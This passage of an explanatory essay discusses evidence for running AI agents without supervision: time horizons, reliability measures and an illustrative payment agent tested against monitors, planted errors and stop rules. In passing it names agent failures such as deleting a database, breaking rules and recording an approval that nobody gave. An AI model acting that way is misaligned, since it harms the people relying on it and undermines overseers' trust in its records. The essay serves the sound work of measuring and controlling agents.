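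The claim is therefore plausible as a statement about which tasks models can complete. It would support removing supervision only if someone had measured serious errors with and without supervision. An operator could do this by randomly assigning similar tasks to supervised and unsupervised runs in a test copy of its system, then having people grade the results without knowing which runs were supervised.

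Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But a separate experiment it ran supports the conclusion, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands. A better rule would require evidence that the reviewer, whether a person or a program, catches errors.

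### Why a time horizon does not justify unsupervised use

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model. The longest turns in Claude Code at the time lasted around 42 minutes, which might suggest that users could safely have left the agent alone for much longer.

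The two numbers measure different things, as Anthropic points out. The five-hour figure measures how difficult a task is for a person, and the model may finish it much sooner. METR also tests models in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences.

More importantly, a 50% success rate means that the model fails half the time. Few operators would accept that without supervision, so they need to know how long a task can be before failures become too common. As a rough illustration, suppose the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work that a task contains. With a horizon of h hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is then

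p = 0.5^(t/h)

A five-hour horizon would give the following results.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 26 seconds |

Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the requirement gets stricter. The usable length grows only in proportion to the horizon. With a 16-hour horizon, the model would reach 99% on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

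Even a 99% success rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Two agents can each fail one task in 100, but one might leave the work unfinished while the other deletes the database. A long time horizon is a good reason to test an agent on longer tasks, but deciding to run it unsupervised requires evidence about its failures.

### Measuring an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability that go beyond the average success rate. They sort them under four properties.

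| Property | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

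One way to measure the consistency of outcomes is to run each task several times and find its success rate, p. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose one agent succeeds in four out of five runs on every task, which gives it an average success rate of 80% and a consistency score of 0.36. Another agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it has the same success rate but a consistency score of 1. The second agent is much easier to deploy, because the operator can let it do the tasks it handles well and give the others to people. But consistency is useful only alongside the success rate, since an agent that always fails every task also scores 1.

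Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well with deliberately inserted tool faults, but some failed when the instructions were merely reworded.

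The results on predictability matter most for removing supervision. Newer models' stated confidence generally matched their average success rate better. On the assistant tasks, however, their confidence was no better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones, and for some of the most recent models it was worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator find the 20% that failed. An operator who plans to have an agent ask for help when unsure needs to test separately whether its confidence is lower on the tasks it fails.

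The results cover a narrow range of tasks, and a language model judged the safety violations. Operators could also improve the scores by training for these tests without fixing the underlying problems. The measures are still more relevant than a success rate alone. Based on them, Rabanser and colleagues sensibly recommend that the required reliability rise with the agent's autonomy, and that companies set minimum scores before moving an agent from a test environment into service. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but not an acceptable replacement for that person.

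They don't specify minimum scores, and no general number would make much sense, because the acceptable rate depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can undo it.

### A worked decision for a payment agent

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A company has an agent that prepares payments to suppliers, and a clerk approves each one. The company wants the agent to send some payments without the clerk's approval.

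The proposed scope covers only domestic invoices of up to $500 that match a purchase order and come from suppliers that the company has paid before and whose bank details have not changed recently. The agent may send at most 100 such payments a day. The payment system enforces these limits, so a mistaken or invented approval can't override them. Everything else still goes to the clerk.

For a baseline, auditors recheck 2,000 earlier payments of the same kind that clerks handled without the agent. They find eight wrong payments, or 0.4%, with a plausible range of 0.17% to 0.79%. Before anyone sees the agent's results, the company decides that the agent's failure rate must be below 0.2% with 95% confidence. This target is half the clerks' measured rate and near the bottom of their range, so the agent is unlikely to pass just because the auditors' sample had unusually many errors.

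The agent then processes 3,000 live invoices without sending any money. Clerks handle the same invoices without seeing its decisions, and a reviewer settles every disagreement and checks a sample of the cases where both agree. No one corrects the agent's errors before they are counted, which avoids the main weakness of a supervised record. The test includes the end of a quarter, when there are more invoices and they are more unusual.

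The reviewers find one wrong payment in 3,000, which gives an upper bound of 0.16% on the failure rate if they missed none. But they found 90 of the 100 errors that the company had planted, and their true detection rate could be as low as 82%. Dividing 0.16% by 0.82 raises the bound to 0.19%, which is just below the limit, and a second wrong payment would have put it above.

At 100 payments a day, a rate of 0.19% would mean about one wrong payment a week, each for no more than $500. The company can tolerate that, but the same test would not show that it could tolerate the agent's errors on invoices of up to $50,000, even if the error rate were identical.

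The company next tests the monitor that will replace the clerk. Before each payment, the monitor looks up the purchase order and supplier and recalculates the total. It catches 48 of 50 planted errors of known kinds. The engineers also withheld one kind of failure from the monitor's designers, and the monitor catches 14 of 20 examples of it. With so few examples, the true rate for that kind could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The company therefore relies on the payment limits to contain new failures, rather than on the monitor to catch them. The monitor wrongly stops 1% of normal payments, or about one a day, which a clerk can easily check. Staff also test the stop control in the middle of a payment to make sure it can't leave an invoice paid but unrecorded.

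All of this supports a first stage of 1,000 unsupervised payments. Clerks review each payment the next day, so they can still find errors that the monitor misses. The company agrees on the following responses before the stage begins.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent sends a payment outside the scope or records an approval that nobody gave | Stop at once, even if no money is lost |
| Three wrong payments among the first 1,000 | Return to approval by the clerk and investigate |
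| The log or the monitor stops working | Hold all payments until both work again |
| The model, instructions or tools change | The approval ends, and the company tests the new version |
| The payment system or the mix of suppliers changes | The approval ends for the affected payments |
| Six months pass | The approval ends unless recent results support renewing it |

The limit of three wrong payments is a compromise. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has an 8% chance of being stopped unnecessarily, while one with a rate of 0.5% has an 88% chance of reaching the limit. The rule about invented approvals allows none, because a single case shows that the agent's own records are unreliable. If the first stage goes well, the company can reduce the reviews to a random sample and consider a higher daily limit, but it would need new evidence to raise the $500 limit.

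Model updates may be the most burdensome part of this arrangement, because each one requires a new test. At 100 invoices a day, the test of 3,000 takes 30 working days. If the supplier replaced the model every two months, the agent would spend about six weeks of each period under test and less than three weeks unsupervised. The company could shorten the test by running the new model on the 3,000 saved invoices in a copy of the system, then testing it on a smaller number of live ones. The saved invoices would reveal many faults the update introduced, but they would not include any kind of invoice that first appeared after they were saved. The company could also ask the supplier to keep the old model available, and change it only when the improvement is worth another test.
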